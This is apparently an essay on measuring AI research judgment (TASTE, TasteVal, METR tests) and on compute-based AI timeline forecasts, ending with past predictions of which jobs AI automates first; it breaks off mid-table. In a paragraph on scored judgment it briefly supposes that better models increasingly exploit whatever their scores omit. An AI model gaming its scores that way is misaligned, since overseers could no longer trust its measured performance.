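Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and labelled each one with the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the paper. Models had to judge whether each proposed method was sound before anyone had spent time or computing power on it. The leading models often rated weak proposals as sound. A stricter prompt mostly made them reject sound proposals instead, and did not make them better at telling the two kinds apart.

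Reviewers disagree a good deal, so their scores are an unreliable standard. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, put much more work into the standard they used to test whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write several proposals for each research question and recruited experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that the researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

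Before the discussion, researchers agreed with each other about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Among confident judgments made after the discussion, agreement was 68%. The team compared each researcher with the pair on the other side, whom that researcher had not talked to, so the rise isn't just due to partners persuading each other. Some of the early disagreement had mundane causes, such as one person misreading a proposal.

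We can put a rough number on what the extra care was worth. Assume that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

The 53% agreement between hasty judgments implies that q is about 0.62, and the 68% agreement between careful ones implies that q is 0.80. A single judgment then provides 1 − H(q) bits about which proposal is better, where H(q) is the entropy of a pass-or-fail result with probability q. That is about 0.04 bits for a hasty judgment and 0.28 for a careful one, more than six times as much. Haste therefore explains part of the apparent lack of an agreed check. But the calculation assumes that one proposal is better, and experts who follow the same mistaken fashion would also agree.

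Humans agreed on an estimated 77% of the final 92 pairs, which the two-point rule made easier. By the same formula, q is about 0.87, so even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on tests of practical work. Each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means very little. The gap between 60% and 77% is only somewhat more reliable.

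Fable 5 did much better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% of them right, or about 51. It got about 55 of all 92 pairs right, so it got only about 4 right among the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Someone guessing would do that badly only about 1.5% of the time, so Fable 5 probably had a consistent preference that the experts didn't share. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this preference was for directness. When two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it, while an expert may prefer the proposal that goes off the question and finds something important.

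A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used very few tokens and had no web search. This is a good reason to doubt the size of the gap, but grant panels and supervisors often spend little more than ten minutes on an idea, so the test is fairly close to how people make such choices.

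### METR's tests of judgment

METR has found the same difference within single models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in earlier METR tests. On a more open-ended research task, it judged poorly which measures of success to aim for and which information mattered most. Later, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

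The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The task is realistic because designing evaluations is METR's main work. According to Newsroom America's summary of coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

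These two results are hard to reconcile. They could both hold if the designs were competent enough to pass some minimum standard but didn't measure anything METR wants to know. "None" also means little without the number of designs. If the staff scored 20, a true success rate as high as 14% would still produce no useful designs about one time in twenty. The rise from one grade to another is a more favorable result than "none useful", but grades like these can't be used to calculate a rate of progress.

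In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) had already tried on Opus 5.5. As with *TASTE*, the standard is other people's opinion. A model that found a flaw all the raters had overlooked would lose marks for it, and nobody would have a worked answer to check, as the physicists did.

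### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Forecasts of an explosion in AI progress assume that AI will soon do AI research by itself. They point out that most tests of that ability use tasks whose success is easy to verify, so they run a series of tests on long, messy tasks instead. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced.

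Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reports that none of the models, including the two that lead its index of general capability, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Others expect judgment to improve along with models' other abilities. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap on their test. The best evidence for this view is Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), which measures whether a model can choose good experiments. The model being tested acts as the researcher on one of eight open-ended problems in AI development. It decides what to try, a separate coding model runs the experiment, and the researcher draws conclusions and decides what to try next. Every model tested works with the same coding model. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one high-end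 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

Sherburn expresses the result as a saving in computing, so a researcher who matches an expert's score with half the experimental computing has twice the expert's taste. The standard for each problem was the best attempt by at least two human experts, from a total of 24. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on this measure, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. Leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

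The second half of that finding needs some caution, because progress did not accelerate when Sherburn measured final scores instead of the computing saved. It doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be right. Extra experiments add little late in a run, so a slightly better score can correspond to a very large saving in computing.

*TasteVal* and *TASTE* both test the kind of judgment AI researchers use, but models beat the experts on *TasteVal* and do hardly better than chance on *TASTE*. The most likely reason is that every problem in *TasteVal* has a score, so a model finds out after each experiment whether its guess was good and can drop a bad one. In *TASTE*, a model has to say which proposal is better before anyone has run an experiment, and someone has already decided what counts as better using criteria that no program can compute. Sherburn says that research taste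 also includes picking interesting problems, and that *TasteVal* leaves this out.

Anthropic has automated some safety research in a similar way. It had AI agents search the literature, propose fixes for one specific failure at a time, such as a tendency to flatter the user, and train a small model for about half an hour to test each fix. The agents repeated this many times, improving their results on a set of safety benchmarks. Benchmarks determined what counted as a fix, which Anthropic cites as a reason the work is comparatively safe to automate. On tasks that are hard to supervise, the people judging an AI researcher's work can miss its mistakes.

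This suggests how the optimists could be right. People can turn some matters of judgment into scored problems, and models then improve at them fast. Wei's footballer list is an example, as are the eight *TasteVal* problems on a larger scale. Longer discussions among experts can also give reward models better material to learn from. But each new score captures only what its makers wrote into it, and as models get better at raising scores, they also get better at exploiting whatever is missing. I expect models to progress at much experimental work as they have at programming, but to lag well behind at choosing what to work on.

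A second argument for optimism is that AI research has not stalled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report of 5 November estimating that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, and most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing research work. If weak judgment were seriously slowing AI research, one might expect to see the effect by now. But Anthropic's human researchers still supply much of the judgment, and the estimate rests partly on an index of benchmark scores, which favours tasks that can be graded.

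The least supported part of the chasm claim is that the gap is growing. Showing this requires measuring both sides over several years on comparable scales. Long series of such measurements exist for verifiable work, but work that is hard to verify has only a few tests, most of them less than a year old. Jake Taylor, who runs an AI company, makes a related claim in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), that AI is advancing faster than people's capacity to check it. He wants public testing tools with built-in formal reasoning checks, but such checks can cover only properties that someone has stated exactly.

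Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish, and the sample size in *TASTE* supports this. Reliably telling a model that matches experts 60% of the time from one that matches them 65% of the time would take roughly 770 independent pairs of proposals, more than eight times as many as the 92 in *TASTE*. A program can mark 770 pieces of code quickly, but *TASTE* needed experienced researchers to read, argue about and score the proposals again.

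## Forecasts built on text-prediction loss

Researchers can measure prediction loss far more easily than research judgment. They can compute it for any text in minutes, without asking experts which answer is better, and it falls along a smooth curve as training grows. In 2023 Epoch AI used a method it calls the Direct Approach to extend that curve and estimate how much computation would be enough to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Of the well-known forecasts, it relies most openly on casting tasks as text.

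### From loss to a judge's verdict

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, assume that if an expert judge can't tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent as the human. They then use the prediction loss to work out how long a model could fool such a judge.

They start from a scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to about 400 training runs:

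loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. If the formula is right, E is the unpredictability of the text itself. For example, after "The kettle is", even a perfect predictor can't be sure whether the next word will be "hot" or "empty". The last two terms are the reducible loss, which Barnett and Besiroglu treat as the model's average divergence from real text, meaning the extra loss per token that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones.

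The divergence is also the rate at which a judge who knows both sets of probabilities gathers evidence about whether a person or the model wrote a text. If people would use a word at some point in the text 10% of the time and the model 5% of the time, seeing that word doubles the odds that a person wrote the text. The logarithms of these factors add up from token to token, and on human text they average exactly the divergence d per token.

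A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, which takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats of evidence. One time in ten the judge will end up sure of the wrong answer, so the average evidence for the right answer is 0.8 × 2.2 ≈ 1.76 nats. That gives

tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / d

Liu concludes in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving the reducible loss doubles the time a machine can last in a Turing test.

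Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the number of tokens a given judge needs to recognise its output. Other tasks can use other units, such as moves in chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to recognise a chess program, the program is very hard to spot in a single game, since most games end sooner. It should therefore play about as well as a grandmaster.

Human judges miss most of the evidence that an ideal judge would use. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a slowdown factor s, so that

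k = 1.76 × s / d

A judge with a slowdown, s, of 50 picks up a fiftieth of the available evidence. Nobody had measured s, so Epoch AI proposed an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person wrote it. In the meantime, it relied on a poll of its staff. According to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the poll gave a median of 53, with a 15% chance that s is below about 10 and a 15% chance that it is above 290.

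### A paper's worth of text

The target also needs a length. Epoch AI started with the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, because it thinks a pure software system would most plausibly be transformative if it automated science.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model, from 2022, has 70 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The formula puts its reducible loss at about 0.25 nats per token. An ideal judge would recognise its writing after 7 tokens, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 after about 370, a long paragraph. To last for 5,600 tokens, a model needs a divergence of

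1.76 × 53 / 5,600 ≈ 0.017 nats per token

That is a fifteenth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. If developers split computation optimally between parameters and data, reducible loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.15. Reaching that level therefore takes about 45 million times as much computation as Chinchilla used, or roughly 10³¹ operations.

The answer depends heavily on the required length and the slowdown, which nobody had measured. Doubling the length or halving the slowdown multiplies the computation by about 90. Epoch AI's estimates of the length ranged from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000, or nearly four papers.

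| Text the model must sustain | Judge's slowdown 10 | Judge's slowdown 53 | Judge's slowdown 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens | 10³⁶ operations | 10³¹ | 10²⁷ |
| 21,000 tokens | 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁵ | 10³⁰ |

The requirement falls from left to right because a worse judge is easier to fool. Convergence Analysis' 2024 explainer *Now this is forecasting* tried other plausible values for the two numbers, which moved the median date a few decades later.

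Epoch AI made two corrections before converting its estimates of required computation into dates. It lowered the probability of requirements close to what developers had already used, since no transformative AI had appeared. It also moved every requirement closer to 10²⁵, the size of the largest training run at the time, because the method gives an upper bound. It did this by multiplying the distance in powers of ten by five sevenths, so a requirement of 10³⁵ becomes about 10³². Epoch AI then compared the adjusted requirements with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress (better methods that need less computation for the same result).

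The first public version, in May 2023, had a median of 2036 and gave a 70% probability by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. By January 2024 the median was 2029. Epoch AI had raised its estimates of investment growth and algorithmic progress in the meantime, and had added the correction for the upper bound. That last version gave

- a 10% probability by 2025,
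- 57% by 2030,
- 85% by 2050,
- 91% by 2100.

Epoch AI said these numbers were not its staff's overall view. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a far more cautious figure of 47% before 2043.

Outsiders disagreed with the model even more. When the XPT analysis replaced some of the inputs with values from superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), the model's output was 53% by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%. With values from experts, the output was 65%, and the experts' direct answer was 16%. People who accept a model's inputs but reject its output must doubt how the model gets from one to the other, though they may also have given their inputs too little thought.

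### What the upper bound depends on

Barnett and Besiroglu don't expect developers to build transformative AI by training a perfect imitator of scientists. A Go program can play superbly in a style no human would use, so competence doesn't require imitation, and another method may need less compute. They therefore mean their estimate of the training compute required as an upper bound.

This answers the complaint that perfect imitation is an unnecessarily hard target. It doesn't help if a model could pass the test and still be unable to do the job, because the figure would then not be an upper bound at all. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, calls the result a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and four of the conditions matter most:

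1. Producing text is enough to do the task.
2. The training text contains the skill.
3. The scaling law holds far beyond the range in which DeepMind measured it.
4. Text that a judge can't tell from an expert's shows equal competence.

These forecasts assume that producing text is enough to do the task. That assumption fails for physical control. A model could write instructions for inserting a network plug that no judge could tell from an electrician's, but somebody would still have to insert the plug. It also fails for science when a paper reports on something that happened in the world. Suppose a paper gives the results of a drug trial with 800 patients. Nobody could have predicted those results exactly, so they count towards E, the part of the loss that no model can remove, and a model can reach zero divergence without knowing them. Asked for such a paper, that model could write a flawless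 account of a trial that nobody ran. A judge with only the text couldn't tell, and the prediction loss doesn't measure whether the trial took place.

Forecasts built on text-prediction loss assume that the text contains the skill, which isn't true of tacit knowledge. A model that matched every bread recipe perfectly would know very little about the feel of dough, because recipes convey very little about it. Other skills do appear in text but make up only a small part of it, so a low average loss can hide weakness in them. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) notes that a scaling law applies only to the kind of text it was fitted on, and DeepMind fitted its law on internet text. If a model reached an average divergence of 0.017 nats on the web but 0.1 on scientific papers, the same judge would catch it after about 930 tokens of a paper, before the end of the second page. Hu, Pan and colleagues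 (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that while the overall loss falls smoothly, performance on individual tasks may improve, level off or even get worse.

The forecast assumes that the scaling law will hold when extrapolated across more than seven powers of ten. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) supports this assumption, reporting smooth improvement with scale in images, video, combined images and text, and mathematics, as well as in ordinary language. Sempere worries that a formula with four adjustable constants can fit many things.

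E matters most here. If models approach a floor 0.02 nats above the true unpredictability of text, perhaps because they can only look back over a limited stretch, no amount of computation will bring the divergence below 0.02. The judge with a slowdown of 53 would always catch the model within about 4,700 tokens, so the model would never get through a whole paper undetected.

Data is another limit. Under the law, training with 10³¹ operations requires tens of quadrillions of tokens, over a thousand times what Meta used for Llama 3. For skills with little recorded data, such as robot movement, the data would run out long before that.

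The law also had errors. In April 2024, Epoch AI's researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that the published formula didn't fit the data. They estimated that the precision DeepMind claimed for its constants would have taken about 600,000 training runs. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into an older version of the forecast, the dates came out earlier.

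Matching experts' text does not mean matching their competence when the written record is mediocre or the results come late. A model that imitated referees perfectly would find a paper's real flaw only as often as the typical referee does, and nobody would call that transformative. Judges may be unable to tell a model's business plan for a café from an experienced owner's, and the difference may show only in the accounts two years later.

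Sempere also points out that the formula works poorly for models whose output is nearly always convincing but occasionally contains an obvious blunder, like the deformed hands in early AI pictures. Prediction loss measures how fast evidence builds up when the judge is reading human text. When the judge is reading the model's text, evidence builds up at a different rate, which depends on what the model writes after its own earlier mistakes. The two rates are close if the model is nearly right everywhere, but they can differ greatly if it sometimes writes things that no person would. In many jobs, one such blunder is enough to ruin the work.

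So the bound is most believable for work that starts and ends as text, has a large record of good examples, and can be judged by reading it. Translation and routine programming meet these conditions well. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested testing the method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go by comparing its predictions with the computation it took to master those games. Games are a fair test of the mathematics, but they wouldn't test the conditions that science fails to meet, because a game is fully described by its moves.

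### Cotra's multiplier for late feedback

In the Direct Approach, a task affects the answer only through the length of text it requires. A business plan and a short story of the same length count as equally hard. Three years earlier, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, had used a separate term for late feedback:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is how much computation the model does per second of experience, which Cotra put at around 10¹⁶ operations, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, around 3 × 10¹⁴. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped. K × P^α is how many stretches of length H the training needs, with K and α taken from scaling laws.

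The computation needed for training is proportional to H, so training takes about 32 million times as much if H is a year instead of a second. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the computation required ranged from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ operations, depending on H.

She allowed that a model might learn a long job from training on a short horizon. Her example was customer service by telephone. Developers could train a model on web text, then on transcripts of real calls, and finally by reinforcement learning on customers' ratings. A call lasts a few minutes, but much of what the model has to learn is how to write sensible English, and it gets feedback on that with nearly every token. She guessed that models trained on short horizons could automate more than 5% of the economically valuable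 work people do, or make it much more efficient.

Cotra's list of such work also included tying knots, painting, gluing and folding in factories. These tasks would belong on the list if late feedback were the only obstacle, since anyone can see within seconds whether a knot holds. But robots were held back by scarce recordings and the difficulty of fine control, and H doesn't measure either. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot with a real robot in November 2026, years after language models had become good at customer service. Of the four conditions for turning a task into text prediction, Cotra's multiplier covers only part of the last one, quick checking.

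H also measures computation but not elapsed time. Cotra noted that for long horizons the model would have to run thousands of steps per second, or training would take too long. A model can run that fast on text or in a simulation, but it can't speed up a café's ten-year lease.

According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the 2020 report gave a 10% probability of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040.

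Much of that shift came from lowering H. In 2020 Cotra thought a transformative model would have to be good at learning new skills, and that training this ability would take long stretches of practice. By 2022 she thought automating AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could help automate everything else. Programming and running small experiments can be learned with short horizons. She also gave explicit weight to scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain, an approach with a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of about 32 seconds in her earlier short-horizon case.

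According to the *Two-year update*, Cotra had seen little evidence that models could be trained to learn hard new skills with little compute. Her view that late feedback makes skills take more compute to train had hardly changed, but she had decided that the first transformative systems could do without those skills. Her 2022 dates therefore depend on how far AI research can be broken into pieces with quick feedback.

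### How the forecasts have fared

It is too early to judge either forecast by its dates, but we can check their inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, found that the computation available to the largest training runs, adjusted for better methods, had grown 10.7-fold a year. According to the review, Cotra's report and a later model based on it had assumed 3.6-fold. *Takeoff speeds update* puts the later model's assumption at about 2.5-fold and actual growth at 12-fold.

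Most of the error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress on a harder problem would be slower, so she lowered the rate to about 30% a year. The actual rate was about 200% a year. With the measured growth rates, the later model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

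That is close to the Direct Approach's median of 2029, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both forecasts now use much the same projections of spending, chips and algorithms, largely from Epoch AI. An error in those projections would shift both dates in the same direction.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the choice of horizon hardly mattered, because Cotra's highest and lowest cases cancelled out and left an average near the plausible middle. That is true of her overall median. For any particular kind of work, though, the multiplier makes a large difference. Taken literally, it delays the date by these amounts, compared with work that has a horizon of one second:

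| Effective horizon | Computation needed | Delay at 3.6-fold growth a year | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 300 times | 4.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 8 hours | 28,800 times | 8 years | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | 32 million times | 13.5 years | 7.3 years |

Faster growth nearly halves every delay, but a year-long horizon still means a seven-year delay. The literal version is probably too pessimistic, since models can do tasks far longer than most of those they trained on.

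Both calculations also failed to account for how much progress would come from reinforcement learning. The Direct Approach has no term for it. Cotra's formula could in principle include it, and in 2022 she expected developers to apply some reinforcement learning to a language model, but with far less data than in the first stage of training. Developers have since scaled it up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and the labs' growing focus on reinforcement learning.

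The AI safety group Redwood Research noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that GPT-5 probably didn't rest on a much better pretrained model, a sign that OpenAI saw weak returns from pretraining compared with reinforcement learning. Pretraining has since picked up again. But Ivanov estimates that a forecaster who watched only the loss of open-weight models would have missed around half of those models' progress.

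Forecasters could try to keep these calculations by counting reinforcement learning as algorithmic progress, but the rate of progress then becomes hard to estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, with all stages of training included, the computation needed to reach an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about threefold a year for pretraining alone in earlier data. This estimate measures how quickly developers catch up with a level someone has already reached. That is easier than reaching it first, so it would be a mistake to use the 60-fold rate to forecast frontier progress.

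The mismatch is clearest in how fast each measure improves. Under the Direct Approach's formula, ten times as much computation increases a model's k-performance, the length of text over which it can fool the judge, by a factor of only about 1.4. Even with effective computation growing 10.7-fold a year, k-performance rises by about 44% a year, whereas METR's time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year. The first measure counts tokens of convincing text and the second counts hours of human work, and nobody has established how they relate. Still, models are not getting better at long tasks just by becoming harder to tell from people.

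This supports Barnett and Besiroglu's point that competence doesn't require imitation, at least for work that a program can check. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for writing code that passes its tests, whether or not a person would have written it that way. For work that nobody can check quickly, reinforcement learning helps less, and a forecast still has to rely much more on what models can learn from existing records.

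## Past predictions of which tasks AI would master last

Calculations from prediction loss and effective horizons produce an amount of computation and a date, but only a rough idea of which tasks AI will master first. To predict the order, people have mostly relied on rules about what is hard for machines. Three of these rules, from 1988, 2013 and 2024, are specific enough to check. They differ on a great deal, including whether machines would do a mathematician's work before or after a car mechanic's.

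### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This became known as Moravec's paradox. People now often shorten it to the claim that whatever is hard for humans is easy for AI and vice versa, which is much stronger than what he observed.

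Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that the reasoning programs of the early 1970s worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves. The best available machine for finding and moving ordinary chess pieces was complex and unreliable.

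Moravec used evolution to explain why perception and movement are harder to automate than abstract reasoning. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. We don't notice how good we are at them because everyone is. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it in absolute terms. He estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more capable than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

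Hans Moravec predicted that between 2000 and 2010, robots would clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients and tune up cars. Later generations of robots would learn from their mistakes, then rehearse tasks in simulation and finally, between 2030 and 2040, reason. In a 1998 paper, available online from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century.

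The part of the prediction about manual tasks has held up well. In November 2026 the leading language models could still hardly load a simulated dishwasher, the kind of chore that Moravec had predicted robots would do by 2010. He had expected engineers to add reasoning to robots that could already do kitchen work, but they added it before robots could do that work.

Moravec's explanation has held up less well. He put the brain's computing power at ten trillion operations a second, and a single modern AI chip exceeds that, so a shortage of raw computing power can't be what holds back a robot run from a data centre. He also ranked social interaction as harder than theorem proving, but language models held fluent conversations years before they could prove difficult theorems. He had simpler theorem proving in mind, though, such as a 1996 program that settled a sixty-year-old conjecture in algebra.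 Common sense also came sooner than a millionfold deficit in computing power would suggest. Moravec illustrated the lack of it with a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, but people had written enough about bicycles and diseases for language models to learn the difference.

### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated the probability of computerisation for about 700 American occupations. It started from an economists' rule that computers do well when a problem "can be specified", meaning that somebody can measure success and readily evaluate it. An older version of the rule required a programmer to write out what to do in every contingency. In 2003, economists had judged that driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque could not be programmed this way, but within ten years computers could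 do much of both.

Frey and Osborne concluded that data could replace the written rules. Given enough samples of handwriting, a program can measure its own errors and reduce them. They thought it was already largely possible to automate almost any task with enough data, apart from three kinds:

- Perception and manipulation, especially in cluttered places such as homes.
- Creative intelligence, because nobody can state what makes a poem or a joke good clearly enough to program it.
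- Social intelligence, such as negotiation and care, because it relies on common sense that people find hard to put into words.

They judged that jobs with a lot of any of these were unlikely to go to computers for "the next decade or two", meaning until some time between 2023 and 2033. To get their probabilities, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not and used a statistical model to score the rest. According to a 2015 summary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Which careers are most likely to be automated?*, repair and maintenance jobs had a 30% to 70% probability of automation, while most jobs in management, education, health care and the arts were below 30%.

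Frey and Osborne's first bottleneck, perception and manipulation, remains in 2026. They mentioned handling irregular objects, recovering after a drop, and staying reliable over thousands of slightly different repetitions, and robots are still weak at most of these. The other two, creative and social intelligence, turned out not to be barriers, at least for written work. Both predictions assumed that someone had to state the knowledge before a machine could have it, and text prediction removed that step.

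In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, uses the specification rule as an example of a forecast that deep learning proved wrong. The criticism is a little unfair, because he quotes an older form of the rule that Frey and Osborne go on to relax. They even wrote that large databases of code might eventually let algorithms learn to write programs to a human's specification, which is close to what happened. Yet their table gives application developers a 4.2% chance of computerisation, probably because the job counted as creative.

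The part of the rule that still holds is a condition on reinforcement learning, nearly the same as Wei's verifiability, and Erdil accepts that part. Frey and Osborne also noted that many arguments about creativity are disagreements about value, and research proposals are hard to judge for much the same reason.

A second rule, that AI would be useful only for the sort of task people already called prediction, lasted just a few years. Between 2012 and 2019 most practical AI learned from labelled examples to predict a label, and economists began to call AI systems "prediction machines". Erdil reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do at the time, and it doesn't include programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation. The economists' description was accurate, and it fits language models too, but prediction also proved useful for tasks people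 hadn't thought of as prediction.

### Erdil's argument from the genome

Erdil thinks that extrapolating from current abilities works for tasks that AI can already do a little. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to reason from the one system that can, the human brain. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, rebuilds Moravec's explanation on that basis. He calls the result speculative, and it goes like this:

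1. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At one byte each, storing their strengths takes 100 terabytes.
2. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. At two bits per pair that is at most 750 megabytes (Erdil uses 400), so it is more than 100,000 times too small to hold the connections.
3. Evolution therefore can't have written the brain's knowledge into the genes. It can only have tuned the design, the learning algorithm and some basic instincts. The connections have to come from learning within one lifetime.
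4. That learning uses about 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30. The largest AI systems have used as much computation or more, and far more data. Where people still do better, the brain must have a better algorithm.
5. Evolution is slow, so the best algorithms should belong to skills that are old and that also brought large advantages in survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage when everyone else is bad at it. Abstract reasoning is too new.
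6. Strong selection leaves little variation. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. A small gap between the typical person and the best, after equal training, is therefore a sign of a heavily optimised skill, and AI should reach it later.

Moravec's paradox seems surprising because people judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than everyone else, which makes chess seem harder than walking.

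The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is weaker for movement than for language, because recordings of movement are too scarce to give AI a large data advantage, so a robot's clumsiness might come as much from missing data as from a worse algorithm. Erdil acknowledges that the fifth step assumes there was room for improvement. If evolution had found a near-optimal design quickly, the extra millions of years would have added little.

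Variation is the weakest part of the argument. Everybody practises walking and gripping from infancy, so it is difficult to hold training time equal for these skills, and the shared practice alone would narrow the differences between people. Where practice varies, physical skill varies enormously. The gap between an ordinary person and a professional footballer is at least as striking as most gaps in office work, and by step 6 that would be a reason to expect robot footballers early. Erdil treats variation as one signal among many and says it doesn't always work.

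Erdil's order puts four kinds of work early: the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill (novels, music, digital images), and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come late because their jobs need dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but their jobs need little dexterity, so he doesn't put them in the late group.

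Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied the argument to the whole American labour market. Three AI models scored about 19,000 tasks from a government database on a scale of 0 to 2 for performance variation, available data, tacit knowledge and the brain's algorithmic advantage. In averages over occupations, management, engineering and science scored as most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least. The index is negatively related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. It isn't much of an independent test, though, because the models had learned from text that already described what AI was good at, and Schaal admits that examples in the prompt, such as debugging software, may have biased the scores in the expected direction.

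### How the orders compare with the record

The two lists are close to opposites, except for surgeons.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Erdil's position | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | Early | Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| Application developers | 4.2% | Early | Models rebuild programs of 16,000 lines from an exact specification |
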